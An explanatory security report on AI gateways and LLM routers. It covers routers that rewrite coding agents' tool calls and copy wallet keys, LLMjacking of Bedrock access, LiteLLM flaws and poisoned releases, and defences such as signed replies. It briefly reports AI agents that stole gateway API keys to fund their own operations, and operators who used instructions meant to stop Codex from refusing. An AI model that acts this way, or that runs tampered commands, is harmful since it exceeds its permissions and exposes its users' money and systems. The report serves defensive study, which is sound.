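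The simplest way to steal is to forward everything unchanged and copy anything that looks like a key. Neither the user nor the model company can see that this has happened. Users may send secrets without typing them, because an AI agent (a program that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer) often reads files and sends their contents to the model. If a coding agent opens a settings file that contains a wallet's private key, the key goes through the router. Anyone with that key can spend the coins, and no bank can reverse the payment.

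Agents also make a second kind of theft possible. The model sends the agent tool calls, which are structured instructions such as a command to run, and the agent carries them out. A router can rewrite a tool call on its way to the agent, for instance by replacing a well-known software package with the attacker's similarly named one. The attacker's program then runs with the developer's permissions and can search the machine for wallet keys that never went through the router.

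The agent can't detect the change because model companies don't sign their replies, and the altered message is correctly formatted and comes from the router the agent was set up to use. Asking the model whether it sent the command wouldn't help, because the question and answer would also go through the router. AWS requires a signature on Bedrock requests, but that signature identifies the sender to AWS and doesn't help the application verify where a reply came from. According to Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (2026), OpenAI did not sign its replies in March, and Anthropic signed only the model's extended thinking, leaving text and tool calls unsigned.

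Users might not be able to spot the change from odd wording either. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the same model rewrite the explanation to match an altered instruction. In their tests on real bug fixes for Django, a web programming framework, 69% of the altered fixes passed the public tests but failed a hidden security check.

### The test of 428 routers

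Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), the team opened an account with each router and connected a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where harmful commands can do no damage. The agent worked on ordinary programming tasks and ran every command the router returned, while the sandbox recorded network connections, changed files and unusual programs. A second AI agent reviewed anything suspicious.

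The team counted a router as malicious only if it had replaced a command or package with one that an attacker controlled. It also sent decoy AWS credentials through the routers, then watched for anyone using them.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid this behind a trigger | 0 | 2 |
| Used a decoy AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
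| Took ether from a decoy wallet | 0 | 1 |

The sample is too small to show that paid routers are safer. One in 28 is a higher share than 8 in 400, and the lack of stolen credentials among the paid routers could easily be luck.

The triggers make it hard to show that a router is safe by testing it. One router behaved honestly for the first 50 requests. Another changed commands only when the agent seemed to be running them without asking the user, and only in projects written in Rust or Go. Other routers may have had triggers that the test never set off, so the count of nine is a minimum. If a credential is stolen, that also doesn't prove that the router's operator took it. Routers often buy access from other routers, and Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) notes that every router in the chain can read the messages, although the user knows only the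 first.

Shou made a much larger claim on X the day after the paper appeared, writing that a router had "drained our client $500k wallet". Bitcoinist's *Crypto Security Faces New Test As Rogue AI Agents Emerge* reproduces the post. The paper's abstract and Crosley's detailed summary of the full text mention only the researchers' own wallet. Without a named victim or a record of the payment, the claimed $500,000 loss is unsupported. The post's figure of 26 bad routers is probably the sum of the nine that changed commands and the 17 that used AWS credentials.

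*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that screened 3,332 replies from 20 routers and found no confirmed cases of injected code. Four routers returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them, but none did so when the team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The team chose mostly English-language services that accept cards or PayPal, and sent single harmless requests with no decoy keys, so their result doesn't contradict the April one. Even if malicious routers were as common among these services as in the April test, a sample of 20 would contain none about two times in three.

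### Leaked keys and weak relays

An honest router operator may still expose its users. In the first of two "poisoning" studies, Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups popular with router operators. Strangers used it to process 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some operators may have been using the leaked key to serve customers, but the team could not always distinguish this from use by unrelated strangers.

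For the second study, the team set up decoy relays (simple routers) with weak passwords or known flaws on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. These drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Other people's routers then sent about two billion tokens of their customers' traffic through the decoys. The researchers could see 99 credentials and 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The customers had no way of knowing that their messages passed through a decoy.

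In 401 of the 440 sessions (91%), the agent ran commands without asking, a setting that developers call "YOLO mode". The researchers could have run their own command on any of those machines by making one simple change to a reply. The 91% figure can't be applied to developers in general, because all of the sessions had ended up on badly secured relays.

### What the June intruder would have needed

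The main danger to the users in Liu and colleagues' study was the stranger who operated the router they had chosen. Avoiding cheap routers would not have helped Darktrace's customer, because it ran its own gateway and the danger came from an outsider who had got into the server.

The intruder would have needed control of the gateway program, where the messages are readable, to turn the gateway into a malicious router. A login that can run a miner may not give that control.

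Theft would also have depended on who used the gateway. An attacker who copies messages can steal coins only if somebody sends a wallet key through the gateway. Changing replies works only on an agent that can run commands, so it would not work on a program that just summarises emails. If the agent asks before running anything, the developer has to approve the false command. The developer's machine must also have access to cryptocurrency, which many companies do not own.

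The technical part of such a theft is possible. Airia's researchers built a LiteLLM gateway that behaved as if an attacker controlled it, and used it to take over a machine running the agent OpenClaw in under ten seconds. Airia sells AI software to businesses and advises them to choose an accountable vendor, but its result agrees with the academic tests. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* examined how an outsider could take control of somebody else's gateway, and found flaws that let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the server. In the scenario Obsidian calls "man-in-the-gateway", the attacker then decides what a coding agent does next (AI Beat, 2026).

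Darktrace reported no altered replies or intercepted messages in June, though without the server's logs it might have missed them. The intruder does not seem to have planned this kind of tampering, because interception makes money only if it goes unnoticed for a while, and the mining set off an alert.

### Filters, signatures and sealed gateways

Agents do little to protect themselves. Liu and colleagues found that four agents accepted altered tool calls as valid, but did not measure how often the commands would run. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 malicious changes through to the agents' actions. Without added safeguards, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode defended against none of them.

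Liu and colleagues used commands generated by their own scripts to test three safeguards that users can install themselves. The best was a policy gate, which blocks downloads from unapproved websites and installations of unapproved packages. According to Crosley, it stopped every malicious command and 1% of harmless ones. But when the attacker knew about the gate and could put the harmful file on an approved site, every attack got through.

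The second safeguard scores each command by how suspicious it looks. It caught 89% of the plain changes but only half of the swapped package names, and raised a false alarm on 6.7% of harmless commands. An agent that runs 200 commands a day would trigger about 13 false alarms daily. When the team reduced the false alarm rate to 1%, the scoring caught fewer than half of the plain changes and almost none of the swapped package names. The third safeguard, a log of requests and replies, does not prevent attacks but helps to identify afterwards which sessions a bad router handled. Fu and colleagues likewise found that lists of permitted actions and review by another model only partly helped.

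None of these safeguards can prove that the model wrote the command. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that model companies sign their replies, much as mail servers sign emails. The company would use a secret key to compute a signature from the tool call, and the agent would check it with a matching public key before running anything. A router could not alter the call without making the signature invalid. The signature would also cover a random number that the agent picks for each request, so a router could not pass off an old signed reply as a new one.

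A signature over the whole reply would fail whenever a gateway changed the reply for a legitimate reason, as LiteLLM does when it translates between different companies' formats. Luo and colleagues built a system that signs only the parts an agent acts on, in a standard form that survives reformatting. The agent's side also rejects replies with no signature, since a router could otherwise avoid the check by removing it. In tests on a widely used router, the system rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones. It added 0.0167% to the response time, or less than two milliseconds on a ten-second reply.

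Signing needs the model companies' cooperation, and in October Crosley said they did not yet offer it. A signed reply also doesn't prove that the model received the user's original request. *VeriRouter* (2026) addresses this with a mathematical proof that the router kept the user's messages intact and added only text from an agreed collection.

Signatures do not prevent copying, which is how the decoy wallet lost its ether. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose handling messages inside an enclave, a part of the processor that even the server's administrator cannot look into. The user's software checks which program is running there before sending anything. The system blocked both copying and alteration in tests, added about six milliseconds per request and needed no help from the model companies. In principle, it would also protect messages from an intruder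 who had taken over the rest of the server. However, the enclave forwards messages unchanged, so an organisation that translates between formats or masks personal data would have to do so elsewhere or give it up.

Bitcoinist reports advice that coin owners keep private keys and seed phrases (the lists of words that can restore a wallet) out of AI agent sessions. If the agent runs commands without asking for approval, the keys should not be on the same machine, because an altered command could find them on the disk.

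## What else could an intruder do with the gateway's access?

An intruder could probably have cost Darktrace's customer far more by running AI models than by mining. A gateway needs permission to call models in order to work, and that permission alone is enough to run up a large bill. The intruder would have needed more than that permission to read stored prompts, take provider keys or get further into the AWS account, and Darktrace does not report whether the server provided it.

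### Running models at the victim's expense

On Bedrock, LLMjacking requires control of an AWS identity with permission to call at least one model. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes how an intruder can sell that access to other people while the account holder pays. The gateway at Darktrace's customer had a role with access to Bedrock, so the role could probably call a model, although "access" could mean permission only to list models.

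Besides this permission, some models require somebody to describe the planned use on a form or accept the model company's terms through AWS Marketplace, where AWS customers buy other companies' products. In two cases from 2026, the intruders had to do this themselves.

CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes an intrusion from May. CrowdStrike, a security company, does not name the cloud service, but the requests it lists are those of AWS and Bedrock. An intruder with a long-term access key tried to call models and got errors, including one about the missing form. The intruder then set up a temporary session that looked like an ordinary login and probably used it to submit the form on the service's website. Nearly 200,000 requests followed within two minutes, or more than 1,600 per second, before the service began to limit them. After that, CrowdStrike saw only a few.

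Most of these requests seem to have come from a reseller's customers, because they varied widely in length and went to many different models and regions. Some produced errors, so the intruder got fewer than 200,000 answers. CrowdStrike calls the impact significant but does not publish the bill.

In the other case, which FortiGuard Labs described in September, an intruder used an administrator's key to create a new user for calling models. The key also allowed the intruder to accept the AWS Marketplace terms, so they did not have to look for more permissions. The report, as reproduced by Red Sky Alliance, does not give the number of calls or the cost. It says intruders typically also create a Bedrock API key for the new user, but does not report one in this case.

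The June intruder could have skipped the form, because the customer must already have completed it for any model that the gateway used. According to Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked*, the form also covers later requests for other models. But adding a model takes permissions that a gateway doesn't need for daily work. If the gateway's role lacked those permissions, the intruder could have used only the customer's existing models, within the customer's quota, the limit that AWS sets on requests per minute.

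### How stolen access is sold

On 20 February 2024, Permiso first saw someone use a client's exposed key to misuse Bedrock. The cloud security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" that May, as Clark (2026) recounts in *LLMjacking evolved*.

One thief used the decoy key that Permiso put on GitHub in June 2024 to make more than 75,000 successful calls to the models over two days in August. Almost all were for a chat service in which people role-played sexual scenes with AI characters, and a small share of the conversations involved the sexual exploitation of children. AWS cut off the access 42 days after somebody first misused the key and about 35 hours after the number of calls jumped into the thousands.

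Resellers run their own gateways. They load stolen keys into a proxy that spreads customers' requests across the keys, and they add new keys as victims revoke old ones. Researchers at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant call these services "LLM Mixers" and have found that the people who run them are often not the ones who break in. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one called Jet Night, which charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Jet Night has told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims noticed the theft and revoked their keys.

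Google's researchers believe that Jet Night could not make a profit at that price without stolen keys. But a low price doesn't always mean that a seller is using stolen keys. Okta, which sells login security, investigated sellers offering discounts of 70% to 90%, and *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports that some of them use free credits instead. A service called Poison Claude collected the $100 credits that AWS gives to new customers, and had nearly 900 active users. AWS pays for that fraud, rather than a customer with a hijacked account.

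The best-known study of the trade is *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), from Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the company's honeypots (decoy systems that record attacks) logged 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day. The study connects the attacks to a business with three stages. Bots search the internet for AI servers that don't require a login. Computers linked to a website called silver.inc then test which models the servers offer and how good the answers are. The website sells access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%, and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

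The 35,000 sessions all took place on decoys, so they are not a count of victims. Not all of them served the resale business either, since by late January 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' internal systems. The bots are linked to the seller partly by timing. The tests from silver.inc came two to eight hours after public scans, so it may have its own scanners or read other people's results.

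Many of the servers that Cohen and Fogel describe run freely available models on the owner's hardware, often with a program called Ollama. Such a server uses its owner's electricity and computing time, but the owner isn't billed for each token. A gateway connected to Bedrock would be more valuable to a reseller because it gives access to commercial models that customers would otherwise have to pay for.

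### Ten seconds from theft to test

Thieves now check automatically whether a stolen AWS credential can run models. hrbrmstr's blog post *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* describes a test in which fake workstations gave decoy AWS credentials to anyone who requested the right file. Visitors collected 52 sets within six days. On 29 August, a machine in Tokyo took 17 of them and tried them on Bedrock ten seconds later. On 3 September, a machine in Brussels took one more and also tried it on Bedrock after ten seconds.

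AWS refused all of these calls because the decoy role had no permissions. The calls went to Nova Micro, Amazon's cheapest text model, which suggests that the thief wanted to test the credentials as cheaply as possible. hrbrmstr considers three motives likely: checking credentials before selling them, getting cheap computing for the thief's own use, and finding out what else the role might allow. The thief also asked for the files in which AI programs such as Claude Desktop and Cursor keep their settings, so AI keys were also a target.

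In Entro's test in 2025, the first attempt to use a leaked AWS key came after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes at the earliest. Those figures include the time it took somebody to find the keys, whereas hrbrmstr's ten seconds began when the thief took the credential. The ten seconds therefore show that the testing was automatic, but not that thieves had become faster at finding keys.

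### What a day of stolen requests costs

The cost of LLMjacking depends on the length of the requests, the price of the model and the number of requests:

Daily cost = requests per day × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and each request has 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. The input then costs 1 cent and the output 1.25 cents, so a request costs 2.25 cents. An intruder sending one request per second, or 86,400 a day, would cost the victim $1,944 a day.

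The intruder's income depends on finding buyers. The resale figures in the table apply if a reseller charges half the normal price, which is in the middle of the range that Cohen and Fogel report, and somebody pays for every request. The first row repeats the figures for a small server that mines Monero.

| Use of the access | Cost to the victim per day | Income per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mining on one small server | $2.40 | $0.02 |
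| One AI request per minute | $32 | $16 |
| One AI request per second | $1,944 | $972 |
| Ten AI requests per second | $19,440 | $9,720 |

Even one paid request per minute would bring in several hundred times as much as the miner. A reseller charging a fixed monthly price would earn less per request, but a single subscriber at $60 a month still brings in more money than 80 small servers mining Monero.

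Real bills have been much higher than those in the table. Mandiant responded to several cases in 2026 where charges passed $100,000 in a day, and some victims owed up to $1 million before they could shut the intruder out. According to Help Net Security, a thief who supplied Jet Night with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. That is about 17 calls per second and almost $2 per call, close to 90 times the price in the example.

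Two dollars would buy 400,000 input tokens at the example's prices, so these calls must have been very long or the model very expensive. Long calls are common with AI agents because, as Zenity Labs explains, a model server keeps no memory between calls, so an agent resends its instructions and the whole conversation at every step.

Cases with million-dollar bills are also more likely to reach an investigator or a newspaper. Kirk mentions a software architect who found a $25,000 charge in April, which may be closer to what a smaller victim can expect. Some press accounts make stronger claims than Google did. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* says that costs can reach "six digits in six minutes", but the passage from Google's report quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* describes large charges "in a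 matter of hours".

The largest bill Darktrace's customer could have faced depends mainly on its Bedrock quota. Intruders sometimes ask the cloud company to raise the quota. TechRadar reports that another intruder repeatedly created and deleted service accounts, which are identities for programs, to get around the limits. Both methods need more permissions than calling a model does.

### Attacks that run on hijacked models

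Some intruders use the access to attack somebody else, rather than selling it or chatting with the model. Between March and May 2026, three operators connected hacking tools to decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers belonging to Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents. Two of the tools were AI agents designed to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The third operator used OpenAI's Codex with instructions meant to stop the model from refusing requests.

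Only one of the three operators named a real target, a French auction site, and Zenity's decoy blocked the attempt before it was complete. Another connected a set of 150 tools but gave the model nothing to attack, and the Codex user sent only short test messages.

Clark describes a similar case that began on 12 June, the day of the mining at Darktrace's customer. Somebody used an Ollama server that required no login to run an automated attack tool for about eight and a half hours, and came back two days later. Sysdig could read the tool's full instructions because the tool sent them to the model with every request. The developer was still adding and rewriting parts of the tool, and all its targets were practice systems on private networks. Clark leaves open whether the tool was meant for legitimate work, though its developer was using somebody else's computer without permission.

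None of these operators had to steal a credential, because the servers were open to anyone. An intruder with a gateway's Bedrock access could do the same with commercial models. The victim would get the bill and might have to explain why the traffic came from its account. Kirk notes that stolen AI access makes it harder for investigators to trace an attack.

### Reading other people's prompts

Permission to call a model does not let an intruder read what others have sent to it. Cohen and Fogel warn that hijacked AI servers expose conversation history, customer information and source code, but models do not retain earlier users' requests, as Zenity Labs describes, which limits this danger.

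If the customer has turned on Bedrock's logging of model calls, the prompts and answers are saved in AWS storage, and an intruder needs separate permission to read them. If the operator also keeps copies in LiteLLM, reading those requires the master key or the database password. An intruder who controls the gateway program doesn't need stored copies, because they can read prompts and answers as they pass through it.

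In another case, which Sysdig investigated in November 2025, an intruder became an administrator and then collected server logs, records of account activity and internal files. The account did not log its model calls, so there were no stored Bedrock prompts to take.

Logging is a problem for an intruder who wants free use of the models, because it lets the victim read the intruder's prompts. Permiso found out about the role-play service this way. The intruder in Sysdig's case checked that logging was off before calling any models. Permiso also found that the most popular proxy program for stolen keys, by default, does not use a key from an account with logging turned on.

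### Taking the keys to other providers

Stolen provider keys keep working even after the victim shuts down the server. If the keys are in a settings file, the intruder needs only the right to read that file on the server, not any AWS permission. If the gateway fetches them from AWS's secret manager, the intruder needs the role's permission to read them there.

There is good evidence that attackers look for such keys on gateways. Amazon found AI agents that spent October taking keys from exposed gateways, including LiteLLM, and used them to pay for their own searches, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Keys also leak from ordinary computers. Okta found dozens of working API keys in plain text in data that malware had stolen from 5,871 machines.

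It is unknown whether the June intruder could have taken any API keys. If the customer had connected the gateway directly to OpenAI or Google, the keys for those services could have been more useful to the intruder than the Bedrock access, because a narrow AWS role would not limit them.

### From a limited key to the whole account

To get further into an AWS account, an intruder needs an identity that can change permissions or take over another identity that can. A role created only for calling models can do neither. In a worked example on AWS's security blog, an intruder using a server's role tries to create a new user and fails, then successfully calls a Bedrock model with the same role about an hour and a half later. The intruder could run up charges in that account but could not gain lasting access by creating a user this way.

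An intrusion that Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025 shows what an intruder can do with broader permissions. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, reconstruct it from the victim's account activity. The intrusion began with a long-term key in a public storage folder that held data for AI models. Anyone with the key could read most of the account's settings, make limited use of Bedrock, and change the code of small programs on AWS's Lambda service.

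The last of these permissions let the intruder gain administrator access. One of the Lambda programs ran with an administrator's role, so anybody who could change its code could use that role. The intruder first tried and failed to take over roles with administrator-like names, then rewrote the program to create a new key for an existing administrator. The first version picked a user who was not an administrator, but a later one succeeded, eight minutes after the theft of the first key.

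The intruder then moved to other identities. Brucato and Clark count 19, but 14 of these were separate sessions that used only six roles. The other five were users, including a new one with full administrator permissions. The intruder collected stored secrets, code, logs and internal files before turning to Bedrock.

There, the intruder accepted the terms for some of Anthropic's models and called nine different models from several companies. A timeline by the security company Acalvio lists only 13 model calls in 53 minutes, although the case is often cited as an example of LLMjacking. The intruder was apparently testing what the account offered. A server with eight graphics processors, rented at $32.77 an hour, ran for only five minutes and cost the victim less than $3. The potential damage was much larger, because the intruder controlled the whole account until the victim cut off access.

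Brucato and Clark believe that an AI model helped with the attack. The code was long and carefully commented for something written within minutes, and it referred to a GitHub project that does not exist. The intruder also tried to enter accounts whose numbers were made up, such as 123456789012. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly strong, because a person would have little reason to invent such details.

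The June intruder could have repeated this only if the gateway's role, or another credential on the server, had comparable permissions. Somebody tried to create a new user at Darktrace's customer on 13 June, but used an IAM user's key rather than the gateway's role. The risk of a wider takeover therefore depends on permissions that Darktrace has not published.

### Why mine cryptocurrency instead?

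If access to the AI models was worth hundreds of times as much as the mining, the intruder's decision to mine needs an explanation. Nobody has identified the intruder, so any explanation is conjecture.

The intruder may never have considered using the gateway's Bedrock access. A script that breaks into servers and installs the same miner on each would not look for a Bedrock role, and the few minutes between the download and the first connection to the mining pool are consistent with such a script. CrowdStrike reports another case in which somebody used a flaw in AI-related server software to install a miner on a customer's machine. That intruder also used an AI server as an ordinary source of computing power.

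A person logged in to the server might not have recognised the gateway either, because the name "LiteLLM-Proxy" is a label in the customer's AWS account and isn't necessarily visible from the server. The intruder would have had to look at the running programs, or query AWS for the role's permissions.

Mining is also an easier way to get paid. A pool sends coins to a wallet without checking who did the work, whereas a reseller of AI access has to advertise, deal with customers and keep finding new keys. An intruder could avoid that work by selling the credentials to an LLM Mixer, but would need to know a buyer. The gateway's temporary credentials would also be awkward to sell because they soon expire.

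The failed Bedrock calls on 13 June make ignorance a less likely explanation, but only if the person behind the miner also made them. In that case, a script might have installed the miner, and a person might have checked the next day what the break-in had yielded.

Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking in future, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but they could do both. The thief in hrbrmstr's test checked a credential in ten seconds with one request, and a script that installs miners could run the same check on every server it enters.

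## How do attackers get into AI gateways?

Attackers found three ways into AI gateways in 2026. Some operators left a login port or an administrator's page open to the internet, protected by a weak or well-known key. LiteLLM had flaws that let outsiders or ordinary users do things meant for administrators. Attackers also twice got malicious code into official LiteLLM releases, which operators then installed.

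### Open ports and default keys

Breaking into a badly configured server takes no knowledge of AI, since bots can find open ports and try common passwords or keys. An open SSH port, like the one at Darktrace's customer, exposes the machine the gateway runs on. An open gateway port exposes LiteLLM itself, including the pages where administrators create keys and add models, to anyone with a key it accepts.

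Some gateways accept a publicly known default master key. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Nearly one in 10 accepted such a key or required no login. The scan couldn't reach gateways on private networks, so the share of all gateways that a stranger could enter this way is probably lower.

Wiz also examined what an intruder could do with such access besides running models at the owner's expense. LiteLLM lets operators write their own guardrails, small programs that check requests and answers. A flaw in this feature, CVE-2026-59821, let a logged-in user run code with unlimited (root) rights and steal the credentials of the server's IAM role. A default master key could therefore be more useful to an intruder than an SSH login as an ordinary user.

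BerriAI, LiteLLM's maker, also mishandled a master key. On 27 May somebody put a settings file containing one in a public code repository, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The key gave access to a deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental product. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used it on 10 October and eventually reached the system that publishes LiteLLM.

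Operators can close this route without waiting for a software update by replacing default keys, revoking leaked ones, and keeping login ports and administrators' pages off the public internet.

### Flaws in LiteLLM

A well-configured gateway can still have a flaw in its software. Publicly recorded flaws get a CVE number, an identifier that security companies and software makers both use. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

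The table covers four LiteLLM flaws from 2026. The version numbers come from LiteLLM's security posts, the *CVE-2026-42271* entry in the open-source flaw database OSV, and the security company Corgea (2026).

| Flaw | What an attacker needed | What it allowed | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | A connection to the gateway | Tampering with database queries | 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 |
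| CVE-2026-42271 | Any valid key | Running commands on the server | 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-48710 | A connection to a gateway set up in a particular way | Using management functions without a key | Before 1.84.0 | 1.84.0 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | A connection to the gateway | Using connected tools without a key | Before 1.84.0 | 1.84.0 |

CVE-2026-42208 was an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and an injection flaw lets text from an outsider become part of a query. The flaw was in the step that checks a caller's key, so an attacker didn't need a valid key to exploit it. LiteLLM's database can hold virtual keys and encrypted provider keys.

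Someone reported the flaw through BerriAI's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding security problems. BerriAI released a fixed version and then published an advisory. About 36 hours later, attackers were trying to exploit the flaw. They could succeed only where the operator had not yet upgraded, but 36 hours is very little time for a company that tests new versions before installing them.

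Publishing a fix for open-source software also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. BerriAI argues that AI agents have made this faster. After the October attack, it announced a private registry that will give organisations fixes for the most severe flaws before BerriAI makes them public. Everyone else will wait longer for those fixes and will be at risk if they leak before then.

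CVE-2026-42271 let anyone with a valid LiteLLM key control the server. The flaw was in a function for testing tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to external tools. Some MCP tools are programs that run on the same machine as the gateway. To test such a tool before saving its settings, LiteLLM started whatever program was listed in them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), LiteLLM checked only that the caller had a valid key, not whether the caller was an administrator, and the program ran with the gateway's rights.

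Operators hand out virtual keys freely because the keys are supposed to give only limited access. On an affected gateway, any employee, contractor or application with a key could run commands on the server, as could anyone who stole one. Since the fix, only administrators can use the test function, as BerriAI's chief executive and chief technology officer explain in a post about a closely related flaw (Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Security Update*).

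An outsider could get around the need for a key with CVE-2026-48710. Every web request has a Host header, which names the site the sender wants to reach. An outsider who put a false value there could use some of LiteLLM's management functions without logging in. Together, the two flaws let an outsider run commands on the server. Microsoft (2026) believes intruders probably used this combination on a LiteLLM gateway where they then installed a miner.

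The combination didn't work on every deployment. LiteLLM says the bypass affected only those that met three specific conditions, and that no customers of its hosted service were exposed. But an operator who upgraded only to 1.83.7, which fixed the first two flaws in the table, would still have had the bypass flaw.

Obsidian Security's chain of flaws let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the gateway. The security company Check Point described a similar flaw, CVE-2026-35029, which let even a read-only user reach administrators' functions, replace their credentials and run code. It also found CVE-2026-59823, which let attackers redirect the gateway's requests to their own server and collect the provider keys.

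Cybernews covered Check Point's findings in October and gives 1.83.9 as the version that fixes both flaws. LiteLLM had already listed CVE-2026-35029 among the problems fixed in 1.83.0, released on 30 March. The two sources disagree on the version, but either way, operators who had kept LiteLLM up to date already had the fix for at least one of the flaws.

CVE-2026-59822 came from a field in which a caller using an MCP tool through LiteLLM could send either a LiteLLM key or a token for LiteLLM to pass on to the tool. If the value wasn't a valid LiteLLM key, the gateway could treat the caller as logged in, with an empty identity, instead of refusing the request. GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) confirms that any made-up token would work.

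The damage from this flaw depends on what the operator has connected to the gateway. An attacker would get little from a gateway without MCP tools, but could get a great deal from one connected to a company's documents or source code. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 2 September, according to Corgea. A week later, Shriki reported that Wiz had confirmed it on hundreds of gateways on the public internet.

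### The poisoned releases of March

Upgrading promptly protects against known flaws, but only if the new version is genuine. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software before it reaches its users. LiteLLM is an attractive target because it is widely used. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) reports that it is present in 36% of the cloud environments in the company's data.

On 24 March attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which most developers install Python software. BerriAI's automated system for building and publishing LiteLLM used a security scanner called Trivy, which attackers had already compromised. This exposed BerriAI's PyPI token, which let anyone who had it publish as BerriAI without breaking into LiteLLM's code.

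The malicious versions stole credentials and tried to spread through Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers that run programs together. The company FutureSearch was the first to alert PyPI. While it was trying to warn others, somebody using the LiteLLM owner's account closed the public report on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled the discussion with spam. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes this as a sign that the attackers controlled the owner's account too.

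LiteLLM (2026) says that the first version went up at 10:39 UTC and that both versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Wiz gives a similar time for the block, 11:25, but puts publication at about 8:30, nearly three hours earlier. BerriAI's official Docker image, a ready-made package containing LiteLLM and everything it needs to run, was not affected.

Estimates of the damage came in August, after researchers examined a 153 GB archive of stolen data. Hudson Rock linked the archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. Another security company, CloudSEK, counted more than 2,500 organisations.

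These figures may overstate the damage done by the two LiteLLM versions. The security company SOCRadar (2026) lists the 2,500 organisations as "reconstructed exposure", a weaker claim than confirmed break-ins. The attackers had also compromised Trivy and could have collected some of the credentials in the archive that way.

The headline of CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations* (2026) also lists "More Than 434,000 CI/CD Pipelines", which are systems that automatically test and publish software. SOCRadar gives the same figure as a count of files. One pipeline can leave many files behind, so the number of pipelines may be much smaller.

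BerriAI deleted the two versions, paused new releases and brought in outside investigators. One of them, Veria Labs, checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. BerriAI then released version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline, which LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes as having isolated environments and stronger security checks. According to the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, PyPI would accept LiteLLM releases only from a registered pipeline, so there was no longer a publishing token to steal, and only an account tied to one particular laptop in BerriAI's office could publish.

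### How attackers reached the pipeline again in October

The next attackers took over the pipeline itself. On 21 October it built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0.

BerriAI's first explanation, published the same day, was partly wrong. The company suspected that the attacker had entered an internal gateway through a recently patched flaw and found GitHub tokens that the coding agent Claude Code had accidentally left in the logs. Several news reports repeat this explanation. Two days later, Jensen and Wang (2026) replaced it in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* with an account that begins with the master key leaked in May.

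This key gave access to the Agent Platform, which could submit code changes to GitHub, where BerriAI keeps LiteLLM's source code. The platform used a token that belonged to an owner of BerriAI's GitHub organisation and had all of the owner's rights, although the task needed only a few. On 10 October the attacker took this token and gained control of every repository. The attacker then submitted changes that made GitHub's automated jobs reveal stored secrets, and so obtained two engineers' tokens.

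The rule about the office laptop could have prevented the release, but BerriAI had relaxed it that week to get bug fixes out faster. After the change, any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Someone also used a third account to delete the records of the pipeline's work, which left investigators with fewer logs.

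The altered pipeline took its code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. Anyone who inspected the source code of version 1.107.0 in the real repository would have found nothing wrong. Checking the signature wouldn't have helped either, because a signature shows who built a package, and BerriAI's pipeline had built this one.

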